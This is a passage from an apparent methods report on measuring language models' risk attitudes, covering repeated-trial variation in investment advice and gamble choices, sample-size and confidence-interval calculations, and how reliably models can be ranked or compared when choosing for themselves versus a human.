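The modal share also depends on how the researchers group the ratings. A group with only one trial always has a modal share of 100%, and small groups in general inflate the share. The same effect made a random chooser look 59% decisive in the pairwise experiments.

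A drone flight can also last up to 100 steps, much longer than a choice between two options. An early move changes the drone's position, which affects the next decision, so small differences can grow. Part of the variation between flights therefore comes from the model responding to different situations that its earlier moves created.

### Asking twice for investment advice

A model can also express a risk attitude through the advice it gives. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of real American households and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. Each profile included age, education, income, wealth and an answer to a survey question about willingness to take financial risk. For 200 households, they sent each prompt twice at the provider's default temperature.

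The table shows how far the recommended stock share moved, in percentage points. The last column covers households, from a larger group of 800, that answered the risk question differently two years later. The researchers changed only that answer in the prompt.

| Model | Same prompt twice | Changed risk answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 35.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 24.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 32.2 |
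| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 34.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 34.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 34.3 |

For a client with $100,000, asking again would change the recommended stock holding by an average of $600 (0.6 percentage points) with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $4,200 (4.2 points) with Mistral Large 4. If the answers followed a bell curve, their standard deviations would be slightly smaller, at about 0.5 and 3.7 points.

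An average can hide occasional large changes. An average change of 1.0 points could mean that every recommendation moved by one point, or that nine out of ten stayed the same and the tenth moved by ten points. The ten-point change would matter more to the client who received it.

The client's stated attitude to risk made at least eight times as much difference as repetition did, even for Mistral Large 4. Across all 800 households, including those that gave the same answer both times, the average movement was 10.5 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 16.3 for Mistral Large 4. If about 41% of these households changed their answer, as in the wider survey, those that kept theirs contributed only about 0.6 of the 10.5 points and 2.5 of the 16.3, and almost all the rest came from the changed answers.

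Bakshi and colleagues checked this by asking about 100 households at a temperature of zero. The average movement between the two risk answers was 12.1 to 17.6 points, compared with 11.8 to 18.2 at the default temperature, and no single model showed a detectable difference between the two settings. They point out that some providers may ignore the temperature setting for reasoning models. The check supports their conclusion about the source of the large movements, but it doesn't show how much answers to identical prompts would vary at a temperature of zero.

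They also tried three other prompt wordings, including one that told the model to act in the client's best interest. These changed the average movement between the two risk answers by −1.4 to +2.5 points, depending on the model. Those figures don't measure how much the wording changed the advice itself, because a prompt that raised every recommendation by ten points would leave the movement between the two risk answers the same.

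### Why human retests are only a rough yardstick

The households in the audit come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a national American survey that interviewed the same families in 2007 and 2009. It asked how much financial risk they were willing to take and offered four answers, from substantial risks to none. Bakshi and colleagues analyzed the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times. Of these, 41% chose a different answer in 2009, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers was 0.47.

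The gap between this 41% and the small figures for models doesn't show that models have firmer attitudes to risk than people, because some of the households had good reasons to change their answers. Their two interviews took place on either side of the 2008 financial crisis, and in two years people may also change jobs, lose money or get closer to retirement. The models received the same prompt again with nothing changed, so their figures contain only sampling variation.

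The average human answer rose only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 4. This rules out a large shift shared by everyone, but many people could have become more cautious while others became less so.

A retest without a crisis gave similar results. In the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 and answered again six months later. The correlation between their two answers was 0.57 for 171 people from both cities and 0.54 for the 109 in Berlin. A third of the Berlin group moved by two points or more, and one in six by three or more. Attitudes can change in six months, so even these figures reflect both real changes and unreliable answers.

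The measurements also differ, because the people described their own attitude by picking one of four levels, while the models recommended a percentage for somebody else. Small changes that would show up in a percentage can be missed with only four levels. But a person close to the border between two levels may change their answer even though their attitude has hardly changed.

Correlation is also a problem because it measures whether people keep their position relative to one another. If a model recommended 60% stocks to every client, with small random changes each time, its advice would hardly vary, but the correlation between two rounds would be close to zero. In a useful comparison, models and people would answer the same question on the same scale, and it would be repeated soon enough that people had no reason to change their minds.

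The Berlin results suggest what counts as a large variation on a scale from 0 to 10. If a model's repeated ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 to 1.5 points, they would move by two points or more as often as the ratings of the people in Berlin. The exact figure depends on how one allows for rounding to whole numbers.

### Fifty models with 100 repetitions

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, asked 50 models for such a rating 100 times each. They also used four other methods, again with 100 repetitions each:

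- The model described itself as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving.
- It invested part of $10 in an asset with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it.
- It chose one of six gambles with increasing risk.
- It divided money between a stock fund and government bonds.

The models' average answers differed widely. On the 0-to-10 scale, for example, they ranged from 0.0 for Baichuan2-7B-Chat to 8.11 for Zephyr-7B-Beta. Some models gave almost the same answer every time, while others varied a good deal. Most of the open models ran at a default temperature between 0.3 and 0.7, which would tend to make their answers steadier than at the setting of 1 that Mikaelson and colleagues used.

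Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a "remarkably stable" risk persona. Their main evidence is that the models ranked in a similar order when the stakes were multiplied by ten or a hundred. In the choice between stocks and bonds, the original ranking explained 73% of the variance in the ranking at ten times the stakes and 95% at a hundred times. In the other two tasks they scaled up, it explained 45% to 64%.

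These results concern average answers, which can be stable even when single answers are not. Suppose a model invests nothing in half of its trials and the full $10 in the other half. Its average over 100 trials would be about $5, with a standard error of $0.50, so it would keep roughly the same place in a ranking if the trials were repeated. But a user who asked it once would get either $0 or $10.

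Ouyang and colleagues also argue that the models' outputs are consistent because the weights were fixed and each question was asked separately. Neither precaution removes sampling variation, and the standard deviations they report show that answers often differed.

Two details of the method affect those standard deviations. When a model refused to say how much it would invest, which the researchers say was rare, they used its average answer instead. Filling in 20 missing answers out of 100 this way would reduce the standard deviation by about a tenth. In the question about self-description, they shuffled the three labels each time, so answers may differ because of the label order as well as sampling.

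A model with a fixed attitude to risk may also give varied answers. In the choice between six gambles, the two riskiest have the same expected return of 36. A risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either, so it could split its answers evenly between them. Ouyang and colleagues score these options as 5 and 6, so the split would appear as variation in the model's risk score.

This problem was worse in an earlier version of the project. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) asked 30 models, most of which they accessed in late 2023, how much of $10 they would put into a bet with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it. Across 100 repetitions, the average stake ranged from $0.71 for Llama-2-70b-chat to $10 for baichuan-vicuna-7b, which staked the full amount every time. Llama-2-70b-chat's answers were also fairly uniform, but several other models changed their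 stakes substantially between trials.

The authors suggest that the wider spreads imply "a range of risk preferences" within a model, but the bet isn't enough to support that conclusion. Its average payoff equals the stake, so a model ends up with $10 on average whether it stakes nothing, half or everything. A model that is consistently risk-neutral would therefore have no reason to prefer one stake to another, and could give a different answer each time.

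## How many trials an evaluation needs

If a model gives one of two answers 80% of the time, five trials will usually show which answer is more common. Estimating how often a model gives an answer, to within five percentage points, can take nearly 400 trials. Showing that it almost never gives a particular answer may take thousands. The number needed depends on the claim and on whether the result should apply to questions the researcher hasn't asked.

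### Finding the more common answer

Suppose a model takes the gamble over a sure amount with a probability of 0.8, so a single trial gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If a researcher asks five times and goes with the majority, the verdict is wrong only when the model picks the sure amount three, four or five times:

P(wrong) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The 10 is the number of ways to place three sure choices among five trials, and the 5 is the number of ways to place four. The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict for other cases.

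| Probability of the more common answer | 1 trial | 3 trials | 5 trials | 11 trials | 25 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 43% | 41% | 37% | 31% |

At a probability of 0.6, five trials reduce the chance of a wrong verdict only from 40% to 32%, and it takes about 65 trials to reduce it to 5%. At 0.55, it takes about 270. An odd number of trials is best because an even number can end in a tie. If two trials give different answers, the researcher can only toss a coin, so the chance of a wrong verdict for the model in the example is still 20%, as it was after one trial.

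Hundreds of trials are rarely worth running just to find which option a model chooses more often. If a model takes the gamble 55% of the time, knowing that it chooses the gamble more often is little help in predicting its next answer, and the percentage is more useful.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this kind of error for refusals of harmful requests, not for preferences. Llama 3.1 8B answered 876 requests 20 times each, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a larger model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label of a single reply matched the most common of the request's 20 labels 92.5% of the time. The majority label of three replies matched it 95.1% of the time, and that of ten replies 97.8%.

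Requests varied widely around these averages. All 20 labels agreed for 68% of requests, so one reply was always enough for those. For the other 32%, a single reply missed the majority label about 23% of the time. For requests related to copyright, the most common label covered only 57% of replies on average.

The figures for larger samples are also too favourable, because Larsen drew the samples from the same 20 replies that set the verdict counted as correct. A sample of ten is half of that set, so it would often agree with the set's majority even if the model answered at random. When the temperature was fixed, one reply matched the majority of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

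Some of the variation came from the labelling. In a check on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, all five replies at temperature zero were identical for 154 requests, but the labelling model gave different labels to the identical replies for nine of those requests. This problem affects preference studies that classify free text, but not questions that require the answer A or B.

Larsen recommends one reply at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That advice suits a test in which the model has a firm answer to most questions. A choice ladder is designed to include questions on which the model is nearly indifferent, and three trials of such a question give little evidence of which option it prefers.

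### Estimating how often a model gives an answer

If a model picks an option with probability p, the share of n independent trials in which it does so has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). In about 95% of samples, the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a margin of error m, the researcher therefore needs

n = 1.96² × p(1−p) ÷ m²

With p near 0.5 and a margin of 5 percentage points, the required number of trials is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385. Twenty trials give a margin of 22 points, 50 give 14 and 100 give 10. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials. Shares far from 50% need fewer trials. At p = 0.9, a margin of 5 points takes 139. A researcher who has no estimate of p can plan for 0.5, the value that requires the most trials.

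*One Run Is Not Enough* (Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho, 2026) tested OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on 41 data science questions from university courses, running each question 100 times. On some of the harder questions, GPT-4o's results split almost evenly between fully correct and failed, so a single run was about equally likely to give either result.

Ni and colleagues chose 100 runs without deriving that number from a target precision. In one of their tasks, which asked for a statistical model of teaching scores, 51 of 100 answers did not address statistical significance. The 95% interval for that share is about 41% to 61%, so even 100 runs don't show whether most answers would leave it out. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9, most of the 100 runs would be unnecessary for identifying the majority answer. Ni and colleagues point to the energy that repeated runs use and advise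 practitioners to consider how many repetitions they need.

### When the answers are unanimous

If a model takes the sure amount in all 50 trials, the estimated standard error is zero, because the researcher has to use the observed share in place of p. Taken literally, a standard error of zero would mean that the choice probability is exactly 100%.

A model that gives the same answer in all 50 trials may still give a different one about 6% of the time. If it departs from its usual answer with probability d on each trial, the chance of getting the usual answer 50 times in a row is (1−d)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when d is 5.8%.

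If a model gives the same answer in all n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often it would give a different answer is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Supporting a claim that it gives a different answer in fewer than 1% of trials therefore takes about 300 identical answers, and a claim of fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. The approximation is less accurate for small numbers of trials. For ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

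In Jee and Shaw's film study, three models never changed an answer when they saw each pair ten times. For any one pair, this is consistent with a dissent rate of up to 26%. Over all 400 calls per model, it limits the average rate to about 0.75%, but only if the calls were independent. They may not have been, because at temperature zero the server may have reused results.

The *Wilson score interval* handles both unanimous and divided answers. It contains every value of p for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard errors, where each standard error comes from that value of p and not from the observed share. If p̂ is the observed share and z is 1.96, its limits are

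[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 19 matching answers out of 20, the Wilson interval is 76% to 99%. The usual normal approximation, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, gives 85% to 105%. For no dissents in 50 trials, the Wilson interval is 0% to 7.1%. The upper limit is higher than the 5.8% calculated earlier because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the earlier calculation put the whole 5% at one end.

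The normal approximation fails in small samples because it assumes a symmetric bell curve and a reliable estimate of the standard error. Near 0% or 100%, the distribution of results is skewed, and every trial in a sample may give the same answer, which makes the estimated standard error zero. For example, if a model chooses an option with probability 0.95, it will choose that option in all 20 of 20 trials 36% of the time. The approximation then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true value of 95%.

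### Comparing two certainty equivalents

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two models' certainty equivalents on the token ladder differ by half a token. Chance could make identical models appear to differ, or hide a real difference. A common standard limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% (the *significance level*) and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real half-token difference (the *power*).

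If a single run has a standard deviation of σ and each model gets n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5% level, the researcher reports a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass this threshold 80% of the time, the true difference δ must be 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So δ must equal 2.80 × σ√(2/n), which gives

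n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

For the gradual switch described earlier, σ is 1.0 token, so detecting a difference of half a token takes about 63 runs, or 693 calls, per model. For the sharp switch, σ is 0.12 token and the formula gives 0.9, so one run is enough in theory. The table also includes Claude Opus 5's spread of 0.312 token from the study by Mikaelson and colleagues.

| Standard deviation of one run | Runs per model for a difference of 0.25 token | 0.5 token | 1 token |
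|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 252 | 63 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.312 | 25 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.12 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too low. An evaluator can't estimate a standard deviation from one run, and the figure of 0.12 applies only when the certainty equivalent lies midway between two rungs. If one model's certainty equivalent is 9.5 tokens and the other's is 10, the second model is equally likely to choose either option at the 10-token rung. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.5, however sharply it switches. Replacing 2σ² with the sum of the two models' variances gives nine runs per model. An exact test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, requires about a dozen.

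No number of runs can separate two perfectly sharp switches that lie between the same two rungs. That takes smaller steps on the ladder.

Comparing more models also takes more runs. Four models form six pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level makes the chance of at least one false alarm much greater than 5%. Dividing the 5% threshold by six keeps the overall risk below 5%, but the gradual switch then requires about 97 runs per model instead of 63.

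Detecting a change from 50% to 60% in how often a model chooses an option, with 80% power, takes just under 390 trials before the change and as many after it. A check for model updates that uses 50 trials on each date can reliably detect only shifts of about 26 points or more from an even split.

### More questions or more repeats

A researcher may want to know how often a model takes the sure amount across gambles in general, not only in the 40 gambles on a test. The result then depends on which gambles the test includes as well as on randomness in the model's choices.

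Suppose the test has I questions with n trials each. The *between-question variance* is the variance of the choice probabilities from one question to another. The *within-question variance* is the average of p(1−p) over the questions, which is the sampling variation of a single answer. If the questions are a random sample from a larger set, the variance of the overall average is

(between-question variance + within-question variance ÷ n) ÷ I

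Repeats reduce only the second term, while extra questions reduce both. The table shows the result when both variances are 0.10.

| Questions | Trials per question | Total calls | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.0050 | 7.1 points |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 0.0038 | 6.1 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.0030 | 5.5 points |
| 40 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.0025 | 5.0 points |
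| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.0025 | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.0010 | 3.2 points |

When answers vary as much between repeats of the same question as between different questions, asking 80 questions once is as precise as repeating 40 questions without limit. Unlimited repetition removes the variance between repeats, which is half of the total variance, and doubling the number of questions also halves the total.

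Spreading runs over several wordings gives a more precise estimate of a model's average answer across wordings than repeating one wording. Suppose rewording a prompt changes a model's certainty equivalent with a standard deviation of 0.3 token, and single runs of one wording have a standard deviation of 0.312 token. Fifty runs of one wording estimate the average over all wordings with a standard error of 0.30 token. Five runs of each of ten wordings, also fifty in total, have a standard error of 0.10 token.

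The between-question term drops out when the evaluation is only about the questions it asks. For example, a bank may have to check how a model answers a prescribed list of 40 questions. Differences between those questions are then part of what is being measured, so they cause no error. The variance of the average is the within-question variance divided by nI, so the standard error is 5.0 points with one trial per question and 2.2 points with five, and it approaches zero as more trials are added.

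The rungs of a choice ladder are also a fixed set, because the researcher picks them to find where the model switches its choice. But the gamble itself may be only one example of what the researcher wants to study. Fifty runs of one ladder give a precise result for that gamble, but a claim about gambles in general is still based on one item (I = 1).

### How much repetition helped in a coding test

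Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems. Each model attempted each problem five times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.3. The researchers calculated a ceiling on the benefit of repetition: unlimited repeats would reduce the variance of a score by a factor of at most

1 + within-question variance ÷ between-question variance

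Among the 14 models with comparable settings, the ceiling ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. In the table above, where the two variances are equal, the ceiling is 2 and the interval could narrow by 29%.

Repeating the problems averaged out little variation in this test because, on average, about 80% of them had the same result in all five runs. Zhou and colleagues caution that their ceiling applies to one set of problems at one temperature. A higher temperature, or a set of gambles close to a model's certainty equivalent, could raise the ceiling considerably.

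In the same data, treating all 495 results for a model (99 problems with five runs each) as independent produced an interval of the wrong width. The interval was only about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, because five attempts at one problem provide less information than one attempt at each of five problems. It was about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about these 99 problems alone, because it included differences in difficulty as random error.

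New questions sometimes cost more than new calls. With a fixed budget, the best number of trials per question is

n = √[(within-question variance ÷ between-question variance) × (cost of a new question ÷ cost of a call)]

If the variance between questions equals the variance between trials of the same question, and a new question costs as much as 25 calls, five trials per question is best. For the programming problems, five trials would have been optimal if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 calls. Creating a new gamble by changing the amounts costs almost nothing, so one trial per question is often best if only the average matters. A medical scenario that a doctor has to write and check costs much more, which can justify running several trials on each one.

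Researchers need some repeats to estimate the within-question and between-question variances. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot of two or three runs was enough for this in their data. To get the within-question variance, the researcher calculates p̂(1−p̂) × n/(n−1) for each question, where p̂ is the share of its n trials that gave a particular answer, and averages the results. The variance of these shares across questions overestimates the between-question variance because it includes some sampling variation, so the researcher subtracts the within-question variance divided by n. If five trials per question give shares with a variance of 0.12, and the within-question variance is 0.10, the between-question variance is 0.12 − 0.02, or 0.10.

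### Comparing two models on the same questions

Repeats help more when a researcher compares two models on the same questions. If both models tend to take the sure amount on the same gambles, subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question largely cancels the differences between gambles. Most of the remaining error is sampling variation, which repeats reduce.

Suppose two models each have a between-question variance of 0.10 and a within-question variance of 0.10, and their choice probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. The between-question variance of the difference is 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.10, or 0.02. The within-question variance of the difference is 0.20, because the two models' random choices are independent. Over 40 shared questions, the standard error of the average difference is 7.4 percentage points with one trial per question and 3.9 with five.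 If each model answered its own set of 40 questions, the standard errors would be 10.0 and 7.7 points.

In this comparison, asking the 40 questions twice gives a standard error of 5.5 points and asking 80 questions once gives 5.2, so extra repeats now reduce the error almost as much as extra questions.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found across more than 100,000 pairs of models that, at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, sampling variation in the difference between two models was usually larger than the variation between questions. In its example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models each solve about half of the problems. If the researcher ignores that both models answered the same problems, their scores must differ by 11 points for a significant result. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many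 answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

This doesn't contradict the low ceiling in the coding study, which applied to individual models' scores at a temperature of 0.3. Wang also found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, sampling was the larger source of variation at a temperature of 0.8, but differences between questions were larger at 0.2.

All of Wang's data come from questions with correct answers. The suggested explanation for the correlation between models' results is that models with similar training find the same questions hard, which may not apply to preferences. A cautious model and a risk-neutral one can agree on gambles where one option is much better and disagree on all the others. The correlation would then be lower, and extra questions would help more. A pilot with both models on the same gambles would show whether this is the case.

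### Putting trials where the model is undecided

Questions far from a model's certainty equivalent provide little information about it. On a logistic choice curve, one trial provides p(1−p)/w² of information about the certainty equivalent, where p is the probability of choosing a given option and w is the curve's scale parameter. For the gradual switch at 9.5 tokens, one trial at 9 tokens provides about as much information as 22 trials at 5 tokens.

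Buchanan and Foster use the same factor p(1−p) to plan two waves of trials in which a model chooses between investments. The first wave covers a broad and balanced set of questions, which gives rough estimates of how the model weighs return against risk. The second wave puts more trials on questions where these estimates suggest the model is nearly indifferent, and may add new questions of that kind.

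The second wave still has to vary return and risk separately. If a higher return always came with a proportionally higher risk, the answers couldn't show which one had influenced the choice.

On the token ladder, 63 full runs take 693 trials per model. For the gradual switch, five full runs followed by a total of about 300 trials at 8, 9, 10 and 11 tokens would locate the certainty equivalent just as precisely. That is about 355 trials, roughly half as many. Testing only 9 and 10 tokens after the five runs would take slightly fewer trials, but five runs leave a standard error of about 0.45 token, so the true switch may be closer to another rung.

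For a model with a sharp switch, the second wave should instead offer sure amounts between the two rungs where it switches. If the model takes the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but refuses it for a sure 10, a question at 9.5 halves the gap, and two more well-placed questions reduce it to an eighth of a token.

Buchanan and Foster derived this plan but did not test it. In their study, they used the same number of repeats for every question of a given type, between 20 and 50 for models that did not provide token probabilities. They accepted the lower efficiency because identical tests make models easier to compare.

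They also show how to choose the number of trials when every question is repeated equally often. If one trial of every question would estimate the risk-aversion parameter b with a variance of V, then m trials of each would give a variance of V/m, so a target standard error of s requires at least V/s² trials per question. V depends on choice probabilities that the researcher doesn't yet know, so they suggest calculating V for a range of plausible values and using the largest result.

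Adaptive allocation must still leave some trials at the ends of the ladder, because researchers need them to estimate how often a model picks at random.

Unequal numbers of trials also distort simple averages. If one model gets most of its trials on questions where it is nearly indifferent and another gets full ladders, the first will look less consistent even if the two behave identically. Fitting a choice curve avoids most of this problem because the fit accounts for which question produced each answer. For other scores, researchers can weight every question equally or use only the first wave.

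Researchers should also fix the size of the second wave before they see its results. If they check for a difference after each fifth of the data and stop as soon as it is significant, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

### A procedure for planning and reporting

1. State the claim, the smallest difference that would matter and the conditions to which the result should apply. With enough trials, even a difference of a hundredth of a token becomes statistically significant. Wang makes this point with two models that answer 60% and 61% of questions correctly.

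2. Make the trials independent, with a new seed for each one and caching off where possible, and show the options in both orders equally often.

3. Run a pilot with two or three trials per question, or about ten runs of a ladder. Allow for error in the pilot itself: after ten runs, the true standard deviation could be 1.8 times the estimate, which would more than triple the number of runs required. If every pilot answer is the same, don't plan with a standard deviation of zero.

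4. Calculate the cost of different designs. Suppose certainty equivalents vary between gambles with a standard deviation of 0.4 token, after adjusting for the size of the stakes, and single runs vary by 1.0. To estimate the average with a standard error of 0.15, a researcher could run 52 gambles once or 16 gambles five times each. The first design takes 52 runs and the second takes 80, so the second makes sense only if new gambles are expensive to prepare.

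5. Collect the main data in a mixed order and alternate between the models, so that changes in server traffic affect them equally. Include repeats on the same day as well as on different days. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, show why this matters in a study of AI search engines. For the same prompt, answers on consecutive days had 34% to 42% of their cited sources in common, depending on the topic, but answers within 24 hours had only 32% to 43% in common. Without the second comparison, ordinary sampling variation could have looked like daily change.

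6. Analyse the data at the level of the claim. For a claim about new questions, calculate one average per question and use the spread of those averages to estimate the error. For a comparison of two models on the same questions, use the spread of the differences.

The published results should include enough detail for a reader to repeat these calculations:

- the exact model version, the dates, the temperature and the reasoning setting
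- the number of times the model chose each option, for every question and each order of the options
- the number of refusals and unusable answers, which Buchanan and Foster leave out of the choice counts and report separately
- an interval for each main result, with a statement of whether it covers only new trials of the same prompts or also new wordings and new questions
- the standard deviation of a single run as well as the standard error of the average, because someone who uses the model once will see the larger variation
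- the planned number of trials, the rule for stopping and the number of comparisons, including those that found no difference

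## Which conclusions about individual models survive the variation

Chance can reverse how two models rank on risk aversion. Suppose model X has a true certainty equivalent of 9.0 tokens and model Y has one of 9.5, so X is more risk-averse. If each model's answers have a standard deviation of 1.0 token across runs, a researcher who runs each model once will find the opposite order about 36% of the time. If the researcher averages 50 runs of each, this happens less than 1% of the time.

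The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. If the true difference is δ and the errors follow a bell curve, then

P(reversed order) = Φ(−δ ÷ (σ√(2/n)))

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. With one run each, the standard error is 1.41 tokens, so a true difference of half a token is only 0.35 standard errors. With 50 runs each, it is 2.5 standard errors. The table gives the chance of a reversed order when σ is 1.0.

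| True difference | 1 run each | 10 runs each | 50 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 token | 47% | 41% | 31% |
| 0.25 token | 43% | 29% | 11% |
| 0.5 token | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1 token | 24% | 1.3% | under 0.01% |

### Why close models stay hard to rank

The *reliability ratio* measures how well a test separates the members of a group:

reliability = between-model variance ÷ (between-model variance + within-model variance ÷ n)

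The variance of the models' true certainty equivalents is the between-model variance, and the variance across repeated runs of the same model is the within-model variance. When each model's answers are averaged over n runs, the ratio of between-model variance to the total variance of those averages rises with n. If both variances are 1, the ratio is 0.50 with one run per model, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with 50. This ratio is also the expected correlation between the models' averages in two separate rounds of n runs per model.

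Even with a ratio of 0.98, some models' ranks can still be uncertain, because the ratio describes the group as a whole. If the true values of ten models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 token, the two in the middle differ by only about a quarter of a token on average. Fifty runs would still put two models that close in the wrong order 11% of the time.

A single unusual model can also raise the ratio. In one experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues, described below, the certainty equivalents of nine models have a variance of 0.126. Removing Llama 4 Maverick lowers the variance to 0.027, but the other eight models remain just as hard to rank.

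Reversals also occur in tests with correct answers. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies 30 times each on six sets of tasks. A reasoning strategy is a procedure built around a model, such as searching through several possible solutions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the top strategy outscored the second-best in 77% of paired runs, and the top model did so in 88%. If the score differences follow a bell curve, averaging five runs of each strategy, or two of each model, would cut the chance of a reversed order to about 5%.

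Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that batching, other features of the providers' systems and randomness built into the strategies may be responsible. Small differences have more chances to grow in a strategy that makes many calls than in a one-letter choice. The 77% and 88% are therefore evidence that rankings from single runs can be wrong, but not estimates of how often rankings of risk attitudes are wrong.

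Known differences between tasks, systems and questions explained most of the variance in results on individual questions, and only about 1% came from some runs going better overall than others. About a quarter remained unexplained, and much of this was probably the same system getting different results on the same question. Such variation tends to average out over hundreds of questions, but less so on a choice ladder, where only the few rungs near the point where the system switches its choice provide much information.

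### Choosing for oneself or for a human

Mikaelson and colleagues also used the token ladder to test whether nine models choose differently when the tokens go to the model itself, to a human it represents or to another AI system it represents. The table gives the certainty equivalents in tokens, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | For itself | For a human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 (8.96 to 9.20) | 7.98 (7.86 to 8.11) |
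| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | 9.48 (9.28 to 9.62) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | 9.10 (8.93 to 9.26) |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 (9.35 to 9.65) | 8.34 (8.03 to 8.65) |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 (9.39 to 9.81) | 7.76 (7.36 to 8.15) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 (9.45 to 10.00) | 9.46 (9.29 to 9.60) |
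| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 (10.01 to 10.57) | 9.58 (9.44 to 9.99) |

Four models have an estimate of 9.50 for themselves, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98. Each switched cleanly between 9 and 10 tokens, so they cannot be ranked from these results, and more runs on the same ladder would not help. GLM-5.2 has the same estimate but a narrower interval, presumably because it gave some mixed answers near the switch, which help show where it switched.

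Llama 4 Maverick was clearly less cautious with its own tokens than Opus 5. Opus 5 is harder to place relative to the four models at 9.50, because its interval ends at 9.20 and theirs begin at 9.02. Opus 5 probably took a sure 9 tokens more often than they did, but a model that switches sharply at 9.05 gives the same answers on this ladder as one that switches at 9.5.

Comparisons within one model can be much more reliable. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was about 1.1 tokens lower for a human (7.98) than for itself (9.10). By the test Mikaelson and colleagues used, this difference is 8.7 standard errors from zero, so sampling variation can't explain it. If single runs vary as much here as in their stability experiment, one run in each condition would show a lower value for the human about 99% of the time.

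Four other models were also more cautious for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3 shifted by 1.82 tokens, GLM-5.2 by 1.14, Llama 4 Maverick by 0.84 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.39. Gemini's starting value of 9.50 is only the midpoint of a gap, so its true shift could be anything from almost zero to about one token.

Five of the nine models were more cautious for a human, but there was no similar pattern for other AI systems. Opus 5 was more careful with its own tokens than with another system's, while Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were less careful with their own.

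Ruling out sampling variation doesn't prove that the human beneficiary caused the shift. Rewording the prompt or presenting the sure amounts differently also moved Opus 5 by roughly a token in the stability experiment. Comparing one prompt about a human with one about the model itself can't fully separate the effect of the beneficiary from the effect of the wording. Five models agreed, which makes an accident of wording less likely, but testing several wordings for each beneficiary would be a better check.

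### Correcting for many comparisons

When the models choose for a human, GLM-5.2's certainty equivalent is 0.36 tokens higher than Opus 5's. Judging by the widths of their intervals, the difference is about 2.1 standard errors, which would be significant if this were the only planned comparison. But nine models form 36 pairs, and a few would probably pass the same test by chance even if all nine models were identical.

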